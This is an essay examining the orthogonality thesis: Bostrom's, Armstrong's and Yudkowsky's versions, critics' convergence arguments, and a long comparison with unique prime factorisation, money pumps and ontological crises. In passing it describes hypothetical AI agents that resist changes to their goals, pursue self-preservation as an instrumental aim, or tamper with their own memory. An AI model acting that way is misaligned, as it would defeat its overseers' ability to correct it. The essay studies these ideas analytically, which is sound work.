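# The orthogonality thesis and its comparison with mathematical facts

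## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, which are the things it pursues for their own sake. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, and it has since served as a premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. If the thesis is true, nobody can infer from a system's great intelligence that it will be good.

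Some critics reply that goals are more constrained than this. A capable mind cannot believe that 2 + 2 = 5 as easily as that 2 + 2 = 4, and none of the infinitely many integers has two prime factorisations. Some pairings of mind and goal may be impossible in the same way. Other critics hold that there are facts about what is worth pursuing, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them and act on them. The strength of either reply depends on exactly what the thesis asserts, and its defenders have asserted different versions of it.

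### Bostrom's wording and Armstrong's exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on an ordinary graph, where a point at any height can have any horizontal position. Each point on Bostrom's imagined graph represents an agent with a certain intelligence and final goal, and he claims that, a few weak constraints aside, every point is a logically possible agent. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent system (one far beyond human abilities) a particular goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part.

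Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is intelligent in this sense if it is good at finding and carrying out means to its ends, whatever those ends are. He borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly given his indifference, and the thesis is about that ability.

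Goals are either final or instrumental. An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, a person who is saving money to buy a house might stop saving if the house came free. Bostrom also believes that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, because these help with almost anything. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It does not conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only final goals.

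*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) takes Bostrom's phrase "more or less" as a sign that the thesis indicates what to expect but is not an infallible principle. Bostrom himself lists some combinations of intelligence and motivation that may fail. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complex set of motivations, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

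In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that such cases make the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version with two exceptions. The first is for goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. The second is for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient.

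Armstrong also drops the idea that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", which suggests a process of change that he finds hard to define. He asks only which agents could exist. Since it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent, he only has to defend the claim for highly intelligent agents. His restricted thesis is that, apart from the two exceptions, "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". For agents that humans could actually build, he defends the still weaker claim that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". He thinks this version keeps nearly all of the practical implications.

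### The paperclip maximiser and the paying aliens

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence with this goal that turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change the goal. In his later paper, Bostrom adds a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi for ever.

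Writers disagree about where the example came from and what it was for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits it to Bostrom's 2003 paper. LessWrong's *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)* traces a similar example, an AI that maximises tiny molecular squiggles, to a mailing-list message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had in mind an AI whose makers gave it some other goal but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on either version, because it concerns whether such an agent could exist, not how it would come to exist.

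Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article by Yudkowsky, considers whether anything intelligent enough to take over the Earth could want only paperclips. His answer starts with people who do not care about paperclips at all. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip humans made, nobody would find this intellectually baffling. People would ask how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for plans with a high yield. They would still grow food and eat, because starving people would make few paperclips, and they would do scientific research wherever better science would increase output.

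An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions as humans who are paid to maximise them, and the answers are the same. Let π be a policy, meaning a plan of action, and let U be a function that scores outcomes, here by counting paperclips. The paid humans and the paperclip maximiser are both looking for a π that makes the expected score, E[U | π], as high as possible. The humans care about U because of the money and the maximiser cares about it for its own sake, but this difference does not affect the search. *General purpose intelligence*, the forum version of Armstrong's paper, gives a similar example. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever trivial task the gunman sets, and the gun does not change how intelligent the person is.

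The alien example shows that planning for paperclips takes no unusual kind of thinking. It is weaker evidence that a mind could want paperclips as a final goal and keep wanting them, since the paid humans keep their human goals throughout. Yudkowsky addresses this gap differently in his two forms of the thesis.

### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Both forms concern tractable goals, meaning goals for which an agent can find good actions with a feasible amount of computation. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not tractable, because the goal contradicts itself. Another intractable goal is making a cryptographic hash (a number computed by scrambling data) of the universe's quantum state equal zero, because nobody could work out how to do it. Making paperclips is tractable, so according to the weak form, "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that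 goal". The design space is the set of all possible minds, and human minds occupy a tiny region of it.

Armstrong is slightly more permissive here. He holds that an agent can have even a logically impossible goal, although the agent will never reach it.

According to the strong form, "the agent is as tractable as the goal". The agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-reflection, and the only difficulty in its thinking is working out how to get paperclips made. The strong form could turn out to be false, for example if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are. The paid humans, or a superintelligence that the aliens were paying, would have no such defect and could outthink it. The weak form might still be true in that case.

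Yudkowsky avoids making the strong form true by definition. When he measures how hard a goal is, he counts only the search for actions in the outside world. An agent that can rewrite itself also has to work out how to keep its goal and how to build successors that share it. If those problems proved especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life, he would treat that as evidence against the thesis rather than set the other goals aside as intractable.

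It is less clear how much inefficiency the strong form allows. In the comments under the article, Yudkowsky suggests testing it by whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), had understood the claim to mean that the gap in efficiency shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence was far too high even if a paperclip maximiser had to be only half as efficient as its rivals, though he was willing to call that version "very likely". He also thought orthogonality was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, which would make its failure bad news.

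Other authors use "weak" and "strong" for different claims. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* defines the strong thesis as the claim that more or less any intelligence and goal are compatible in any given environment, and the weak thesis as the claim that they are compatible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they count only against the strong thesis as the paper defines it. They do not bear on whether a suitable agent exists somewhere in the space of possible minds.

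### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not how often intelligence and good goals occur together. Its name can suggest the second reading. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the most popular answers on a statistics website equate "orthogonal" with "not correlated". But an agent with a certain goal could exist without that goal being as likely as any other in the systems that people build. Armstrong concludes that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals.

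The thesis requires only that, for a given goal, at least one possible agent of some design has it, so some kinds of mind may be unable to hold some goals. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Its goals can only be functions of its sensory input, so a programmer could not easily make it care about filling the world with large diamonds.

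Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than the thesis makes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the thesis as assuming an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but it would refute the thesis only if every possible intelligence had to resemble an evolved one in this respect, and Bostrom expressly contrasts artificial minds with evolved creatures on this point. The objection is stronger against the assumption that arbitrary goals are a realistic prospect.

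The thesis does not imply moral relativism either. Yudkowsky presents it as a description of which minds could exist, and saying that a paperclip maximiser is possible does not endorse its goal. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, stresses that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about doing what they recommend. Bostrom had already accepted in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, but he insisted that its designers would have to choose its original motivations.

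### The opposing view

The view most directly opposed to orthogonality is that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goal, or with one of a few. Arbital calls such theories "inevitablist". One example is the theory that any AI will come to pursue only its own survival. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and embrace the value of all sapient life.

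In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way to deny the orthogonality thesis. Incompleteness is the claim that there are some goals no human-designed superintelligence could have. Convergence is the claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis as he states it for superintelligences that people could build, but people are often arguing about Convergence. A single unreachable goal would establish Incompleteness, while Convergence requires that nearly every goal be unreachable, even for designers who anticipate the problem and try to avoid it.

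Armstrong cites two serious defenders of convergence. András Kornai builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Mark Waser holds that certain moralities are attractors towards which any AI will drift if it starts under some mild constraints. Armstrong suspects that convergence appeals to people largely because of its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow one morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish one task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how well a chess computer would have to play before it began to feed the hungry. The question challenges the view that efficiency alone brings morality, but doesn't affect those who think reason includes more than efficiency.

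Many defences of convergence rely on two positions from moral philosophy. One is moral realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Some accounts add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and the debate over orthogonality concerns this fuller sense. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares moral agreement to agreement about a bomb, which people cannot make safe by all deciding that it is.

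According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, at least to some degree, although stronger desires or an illness such as depression may defeat the motive. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary, and hold that a moral judgement motivates a person only in combination with some desire that the person might have lacked. If realism and internalism are both true, and a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know the moral facts, then high intelligence seems to lead to at least some moral motivation.

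## Unique factorisation and the theorems that restrict goals

The comparison between goals and prime factorisation comes from a short exchange on Arbital, the website that carried Yudkowsky's article on the thesis. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) complained that the thesis can be read as either true but useless or useful but implausible. He worried that supporters could use the first reading to defend the thesis and then draw conclusions that require the second, without noticing the switch.

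He asked whether each of these agents could be arbitrarily powerful:

- an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A
- a paperclip maximiser
- an agent that maximises phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning materials gave off, and which does not exist
- an agent that is not reflective, meaning that it does not reason about itself
- an agent whose values are aligned with humanity's

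Supporters of the thesis had told Geraschenko that the agent with circular preferences was impossible, because the space of goals excludes such preferences. He expected it to exclude other things too, for example once an agent understood symmetry. He therefore wanted to know what "any goal" covers. If it covers every goal that the current understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, the thesis is probably false, because a better understanding would exclude more. If it covers whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology.

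Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knew of that relies on the thesis still works if circular preferences are excluded, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both remain possible. He admitted that one of his arguments for the thesis, the size of mind design space, could equally support the possibility of an agent with circular preferences. He concluded that this argument might be too crude to serve as more than an "intuition pump".

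Geraschenko said that this was his point. He had picked circular preferences because the size of the space seems to support them, but they fail for another reason. To him, the thesis "feels like claiming the existence of an integer with two distinct prime factorizations" on the grounds that there are so many integers. He called mind design space "vast, but not arbitrary", and thought some theorem could probably show that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

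Yudkowsky answered that size was only the first and weakest of six arguments in his article. He wrote that "All AIs have property P" has many chances to be wrong, while "At least one AI has property P" has many chances to be right. He agreed that this does not settle the matter, and that treating it as decisive would prove far too much. He kept the argument to correct people who start by asking what AIs will want and then guess, for instance, that AIs will mostly want to be left alone.

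### Counting possible minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, had already made this argument with numbers, for minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* uses the example of a billion yes-or-no design choices. The main Arbital article uses a million bits, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible minds, a number with 301,030 digits. A claim that some mind has property P is true if even one of these minds has it, so it has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and a claim that no mind has P has as many chances to be false.

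If each of N minds had a property with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one had it would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N has 301,030 digits, this is practically 1 even if p is as small as one in 10^300,000. But minds are not independent in this way. If a property contradicts something that all the minds have in common, p is zero for every one of them, and the probability that at least one has the property is also zero, however large N is. Knowing N is therefore not enough to tell whether a property is ruled out in this way.

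Yudkowsky's 2008 essay partly allows for this, since it claims that mind design space contains at least one mind with almost any "logically consistent" property. The qualification rules out contradictions, but critics of the thesis can reply that they doubt whether great intelligence is consistent with certain goals. Arbital concedes that the size of the space gives such critics a reason to accept at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. They could grant that a mind with the strange goal exists somewhere in the space and still expect it to be weak, defective or limited in how intelligent it could become.

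### How a proof defeats every candidate

A million binary digits can represent 2^1,000,000 different whole numbers, one for each mind in Arbital's example. None of these numbers has two prime factorisations, because every integer above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. For example, 1200 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, and the only way to vary this factorisation is to reorder it.

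Every integer above 1 has at least one prime factorisation. If the number is not prime, it splits into smaller factors, and any of these that are not prime split again. The factors keep getting smaller, so the process must stop, and it stops only when all of them are prime.

The proof that there is only one factorisation uses Euclid's lemma: if a prime p divides a product ab, then p divides a or p divides b. This can fail for numbers that are not prime. For instance, 10 divides 4 × 15 = 60 but neither 4 nor 15. To prove the lemma, suppose that p divides ab but not a. The only factors of p are 1 and p, so p and a have no common factor above 1. For any two such numbers there are integers x and y that satisfy px + ay = 1. Multiplying by b gives pbx + aby = b. Both terms on the left are multiples of p, the second because p divides ab, so p divides their sum, b.

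Now suppose that some integers have two different prime factorisations, and let n be the smallest of them:

n = p₁ × p₂ × … × pᵣ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₛ

The prime p₁ divides the product of the q's, so by repeated use of the lemma it divides one of them. That q is prime, so it equals p₁. Dividing both sides by this shared prime leaves a smaller number that still has two different factorisations. (If no primes were left, the two factorisations would have been the same.) But n was supposed to be the smallest such number, so no such number exists.

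This proof derives a contradiction from properties that all integers share, rather than checking integers one at a time, so having more integers to search does not make finding an exception more likely. A theorem that ruled out a goal for highly intelligent agents would similarly have to start from what all such agents have in common, such as skill at prediction and planning, and show that this is incompatible with having the goal.

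A large supply of candidates sometimes contains something surprising. Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of four other positive fifth powers, but 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Before anyone found this counterexample, the abundance of integers was equally compatible with the conjecture being true or false.

An example, or a route to one, is much better evidence than a count. Geraschenko relied on this himself when he discussed whether the agent with humanity's values could be arbitrarily powerful. He did not find the orthogonality thesis a convincing reason to believe it could. He found it more convincing that humanity could "grow up" to have arbitrarily high cognitive power.

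### Why the number system matters

Unique factorisation also depends on the number system. Consider all numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are ordinary integers and √−5 is a number whose square is −5. These numbers can be added, subtracted and multiplied without leaving the system, and the ordinary integers are among them. In this system 6 has two factorisations:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

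The second product is correct because it equals 1 − (−5), which is 6. But it counts as a genuine second factorisation only if its factors do not split further.

The norm, which is a² + 5b² for the number a + b√−5, shows that the factorisations really are different. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. The norms of 2 and 3 are 4 and 9, and both 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 have norm 6. The only numbers with norm 1 are 1 and −1, and multiplying by these changes nothing except signs. So if any of the four factors were a product of two numbers other than 1 and −1, each of those numbers would have norm 2 or 3. No number in the system has such a norm, because the norm is a perfect square if b is 0 and at least 5 otherwise. So none of the four factors splits, and changing signs does not turn 2 or 3 into 1 + √−5 or 1 − √−5.

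The earlier proof does not work here because Euclid's lemma fails. The number 2 divides the product (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), which is 6, but it divides neither factor, since half of either factor is not in the system.

Similarly, a theorem about minds would apply to some class of minds and could fail outside it. Geraschenko suspected that if his non-reflective agent easily counts as a possible mind, the definition of mind space is too broad to be useful. He wanted people to study the part of mind space that matters for getting a good outcome. Yudkowsky replied that arbitrarily powerful non-reflective agents might be possible in theory, but that this would reveal little about most of the AIs that would exist in the long run. He did think that people might build very powerful ones in the shorter term.

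The limitation applies to defenders of the thesis as well as to critics. Arbital mentions formulas for ideal agents that have enormous computing power and can pursue any chosen goal. The simplest of these agents cannot modify themselves, and the article acknowledges that self-reflection could still, in theory, undermine orthogonality. A theorem about reflective agents would not restrict the goals of agents that never reflect.

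### Circular preferences and the money pump

The usual argument against circular preferences is that an agent with them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for each improvement. It starts with A and ten units. A trader offers C for A and one unit, then B for C and one unit, then A for B and one unit, and the agent accepts each time. It now has A again but only seven units, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

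*Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates how someone might form such preferences with an example set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher of two neighbouring ranks because it brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays much more. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

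One reply is that an agent that knows all three offers in advance would not make all three trades, because it can work backwards from the last one. At the third offer, it would trade B and eight units for A and seven. Accepting the second offer therefore means finishing with A and seven units, and the agent would rather keep C and nine, so it will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, it accepts the first offer, pays one unit for C, which it prefers to A, and then stops trading.

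Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, devised a pump that exploits even this agent. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to take one unit and leave it with A, with no further offers. If the agent refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C. The agent works backwards:

1. At the last offer, it would take C, which it prefers to A.
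2. At the middle offer, the choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B.
3. At the opening offer, the choice is therefore between B and A with one unit less. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays.

The agent has paid to keep something it already had. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz repeat the pattern with differences of a cent and extract more than a million dollars from an agent whose preferences never change. Earlier pumps of this kind assumed that an agent would go on trusting its own rationality even after an irrational move. The new one requires a weaker assumption, because every move that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading.

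The agent might still escape by refusing the opening offer, on the grounds that it prefers B to "A with one unit less, when I could have kept A for nothing". *Money-Pump Arguments* responds that outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and argues that caring about this one is not rational. Without some such rule, any series of choices could look consistent if the outcomes were described in enough detail. But the rule limits what an agent may rationally care about, and someone who, like Bostrom, uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to given ends has no obvious reason to accept it.

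Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it restricts goals much less than unique factorisation restricts integers. A programmer could write a program with circular preferences today. The argument shows that such an agent would lose out in some possible situations, whereas an integer with two prime factorisations cannot exist.

The paperclip maximiser also passes the test easily. If one plan yields more paperclips than a second, and the second more than a third, then the first yields more than the third, so ranking outcomes by the number of paperclips can never produce a circle. The maximiser can also meet a much more demanding standard, expected utility theory, most of which *Money-Pump Arguments* tries to defend by similar means. On this theory, a rational agent ranks its options by the sum of P(o) × u(o) over the possible outcomes o, where P(o) is an outcome's probability and u(o) is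 a number for how much the agent values it. The function u could count paperclips or happy lives.

This weakens Geraschenko's charge that excluding circular preferences makes the thesis a tautology. A defender can exclude them because of their form, without first finding out which goals powerful agents have. The claim that agents could have any goal of the permitted form is then still substantive.

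### Contradictory goals and goals about phlogiston

Some goals are logically impossible to achieve, such as Arbital's example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Every plan fails equally at this goal, so it gives an agent no reason to choose one plan over another. Yudkowsky sets such goals aside as intractable. This exclusion does not make his thesis empty, because a goal's tractability does not depend on which minds turn out to have it.

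Arbital also concedes that the thesis is not literally universal. It is meant for goals that concern only results. Making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips is not such a goal, because it also specifies how the agent must think.

Phlogiston is a harder case, because the goal of maximising it contains no contradiction. An agent could adopt this goal while it believed the old chemistry and then learn that phlogiston does not exist. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world, and its goal may make sense only in its old model. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which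 atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, it may be unclear which states satisfy its goal.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Suppose U scores the states of the old model, and φ matches each state of the new model with states of the old one, using probabilities where the match is uncertain. The agent can then score a new state by applying U to the old states that φ matches with it. De Blanc looks for the φ that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible.

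De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five positions, not four as it had believed. His program's best translation matched the old ends with the new ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The example is very small, and he describes the method as ad hoc. It would take too much computation for large models. It also relies on the old and new models having a similar structure, and it is unclear how much of the old chemistry would have to survive for "more phlogiston" to have a sensible translation.

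Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that the phlogiston maximiser and the paperclip maximiser do not get different answers, and referred him to a thought experiment about diamonds. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an agent with vast computing power wants as much diamond as possible. It defines diamond as carbon atoms each joined to four others, and it can consider only worlds whose basic ingredients are atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, it concludes that a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating that physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

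An agent with accurate beliefs could behave the same way if it gave every world without basic carbon atoms the same score. It would know that such atoms almost certainly don't exist, but only the remote possibility that they do would affect its choices. A phlogiston maximiser could likewise be an excellent chemist and still devote itself to the slim chance that phlogiston is real. If it became completely certain that phlogiston is impossible, all its plans would score the same, as with the apples. Such an agent could exist and be intelligent, although its goal might give it little or nothing to do.

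Geraschenko also asked whether a paperclip maximiser might become more flexible about what it counts as a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. Arbital describes a similar problem for the diamond maximiser. When the maximiser learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bond, counts as carbon, and its original goal may not settle the question. Intelligence and goals are therefore connected, because learning more can force an agent to make its goal more precise. But learning more would not change the goal from making diamonds to protecting sapient life unless something else in the agent caused that change.

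### Changing a goal to influence others

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* may contain the argument closest to the result that Geraschenko expected. In this paper, greater intelligence leads an agent to change its own final goal, because it understands game theory better and sees how much it could gain from the change.

Suppose a pure paperclip maximiser promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Her help would gain it ten paperclips, and the reward would use up three. Once Alice has helped, the agent does better by keeping the three, and Alice foresees this and doesn't help. But if the agent visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise is worse for it than losing three paperclips, Alice can trust it. It then gains seven paperclips instead of none, so its original goal gives it a reason to make the change.

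Bargaining can have a similar effect. If two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would both get nothing. The paper also describes agents that change their goals so that they cannot bear to give in to blackmail, which makes them poor targets. In all these cases, the agent has to care how others will treat it, and they must be able to observe at least part of its goal.

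A series of such changes can leave an agent with a goal very different from its original one. In one of the paper's stories, a paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and each agrees to value both products equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared standard the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, even though it judged each change an improvement when it made it.

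Competition could push many agents towards the same goal. The paper describes a scenario in which many agents fight over scarce resources, have the same technology, do not coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Any agent that gave more weight to influencing the others would gain resources, so the survivors would eventually value almost nothing else. They might still differ in how they behave. Aggressive agents do well against passive ones and badly against each other, so a mixture of the two could be stable.

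These examples count only against the paper's own strong thesis, which is about any given environment. They don't count against Yudkowsky's weak form, and they don't clearly refute his strong form, because the paperclip maximiser loses out when other agents distrust it, not because wanting paperclips makes it worse at thinking. The paper accepts that the full thesis holds for an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment, since such an agent need not care how others treat it.

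### A possible theorem and a known one

At the end of the exchange, Geraschenko accepted that it is unreasonable to expect every powerful AI to converge on one goal, and that the counting argument helps to dispel this expectation. But he pointed out that orthogonality could be false even if convergence is not inevitable, since powerful agents might be able to have a wide range of goals but not every possible goal. He thought the remaining arguments in Yudkowsky's article did not show that the thesis is true of the agents people ought to care about.

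Geraschenko's comparison refutes the argument from size. The large number of possible minds is, on its own, no better a reason to believe in paperclip maximisers than the large number of integers is to believe in an integer with two prime factorisations. However, the comparison does not show that paperclip maximisers are impossible. Unique factorisation has a short proof, whereas Geraschenko did not prove that intelligence excludes any particular goal and only expected that such theorems exist. The best-supported restrictions so far concern contradictions and the form of an agent's preferences, and the goal of making paperclips satisfies them.

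## What it could mean to prefer a factorisation

"Preferring a factorisation" can mean several things, most of which are not absurd. Geraschenko's comparison was about whether certain things can exist, such as an integer with two prime factorisations or a powerful agent with a certain goal, but it could also be read as a comparison with preferences. If an intelligent agent could have any final goal, it seems that it could prefer any factorisation of a number, even a false one, and that sounds absurd. Neither Geraschenko nor Yudkowsky argued this way.

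### Five agents with tiles

Suppose an agent has 24 square tiles and wants to lay them in a rectangle. The possible rectangles are 1 × 24, 2 × 12, 3 × 8 and 4 × 6.

An agent with 24 tiles might believe that 24 = 5 × 5. If it tries to lay five rows of five, it ends up one tile short. Its goal of completing a rectangle is ordinary, but its belief is false, and the missing tile gives it a reason to reconsider.

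Another agent breaks a tile and has 23 left. These will only go in a single row, because 23 is prime. The agent wishes 23 were composite, that is, a product of two smaller whole numbers. It could buy another tile, or leave one out and lay two rows of eleven. Either plan would change how many tiles it lays, but 23 would still be prime.

An agent might also prefer 4 × 6 to 3 × 8. Both products equal 24, so this preference involves no mistake. A 4 × 6 rectangle of tiles has a perimeter of 20 tile-widths and a 3 × 8 rectangle has a perimeter of 22, so an agent paying for edging would choose 4 × 6. An agent with a narrow corridor to cover might choose 3 × 8. Unique factorisation is consistent with either choice, because it concerns prime factors, and both products split further into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3.

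An agent that wants a screen to show "23 = 4 × 6" may know that the equation is false. It wants those symbols to appear, which it can achieve by typing them.

Finally, an agent might want the number of objects in each group to be prime. It could divide its 24 tiles into groups of 11 and 13. If it thought 9 was prime, it might make groups of 2, 9 and 13 and fail by its own standard, so being good at arithmetic helps an agent with this goal.

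The orthogonality thesis easily allows the preference for 4 × 6, the wish for symbols on a screen and the wish for prime groups. It does not imply that a highly intelligent agent could believe that 24 = 5 × 5, because the thesis is about goals, not beliefs. Only the agent that wishes 23 were composite wants a mathematical falsehood to be true.

### Why the wish about 23 has no effect

Let U(o) be 1 if 23 is composite in outcome o, and 0 otherwise. Since 23 is prime whatever happens, U(o) is 0 for every outcome. The expected score of a policy π is the sum over outcomes of P(o | π) × U(o), where P(o | π) is the probability of o under π. Every term in this sum is 0, so every policy has an expected score of 0.

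The same is true of any score that depends only on a necessary truth, meaning something that could not have been otherwise. Such a score has the same value, c, in every outcome, and the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1. Therefore

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × c = c

for every π. The agent has no reason to choose one policy over another, just as it has none if it wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd.

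Adding the wish to an ordinary goal makes no difference either. If V scores outcomes by how many tiles the agent lays, then E[V + U | π] = E[V | π] + c. Adding the same constant to every policy's score doesn't change how the policies rank, so the agent acts as it would if it cared only about tiles.

It is debatable whether a wish that 23 were composite is a goal at all. The philosopher Michael Smith defended a theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. An agent that knows that nothing could make 23 composite might have this disposition, but it would never act on it. If the agent came to believe that painting the tiles red would make 23 composite, it would start painting, but its behaviour would then depend on a false belief as well as on the wish.

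### When the mathematics is uncertain

Real agents do not know every mathematical truth. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that n points on a plane can form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved this 80 years later, as Kucharski relates in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*. The conjecture had been false all along, but a well-informed person could reasonably have thought it probable.

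Some doubt may be appropriate even about simple cases. In *Infinite Certainty*, de Blanc (2008) quotes Yudkowsky's view that nobody could be 99.99 per cent confident that 53 is prime. Yudkowsky reasoned that a person who made 10,000 independent claims of this sort, checking each in a new way, would be wrong more than once.

Suppose an agent is 70 per cent confident that 1,957 is composite and wants this to be true, scoring 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. Nothing the agent does can affect the answer, so its expected score is always 0.7. Even a complete search for factors would not raise this expectation, because the agent gives it a 70 per cent chance of revealing a score of 1 and a 30 per cent chance of revealing a score of 0. But if the agent has 1,957 tiles and wants to lay them in several equal rows, the search is useful. It would find that 1,957 = 19 × 103, and the agent could lay 19 rows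 of 103 tiles.

An agent might instead want to be confident that 1,957 is composite. This goal concerns the agent's own state of mind, so the agent could achieve it by avoiding evidence against the claim or by tampering with its own memory. The goal resembles wanting false symbols on a screen.

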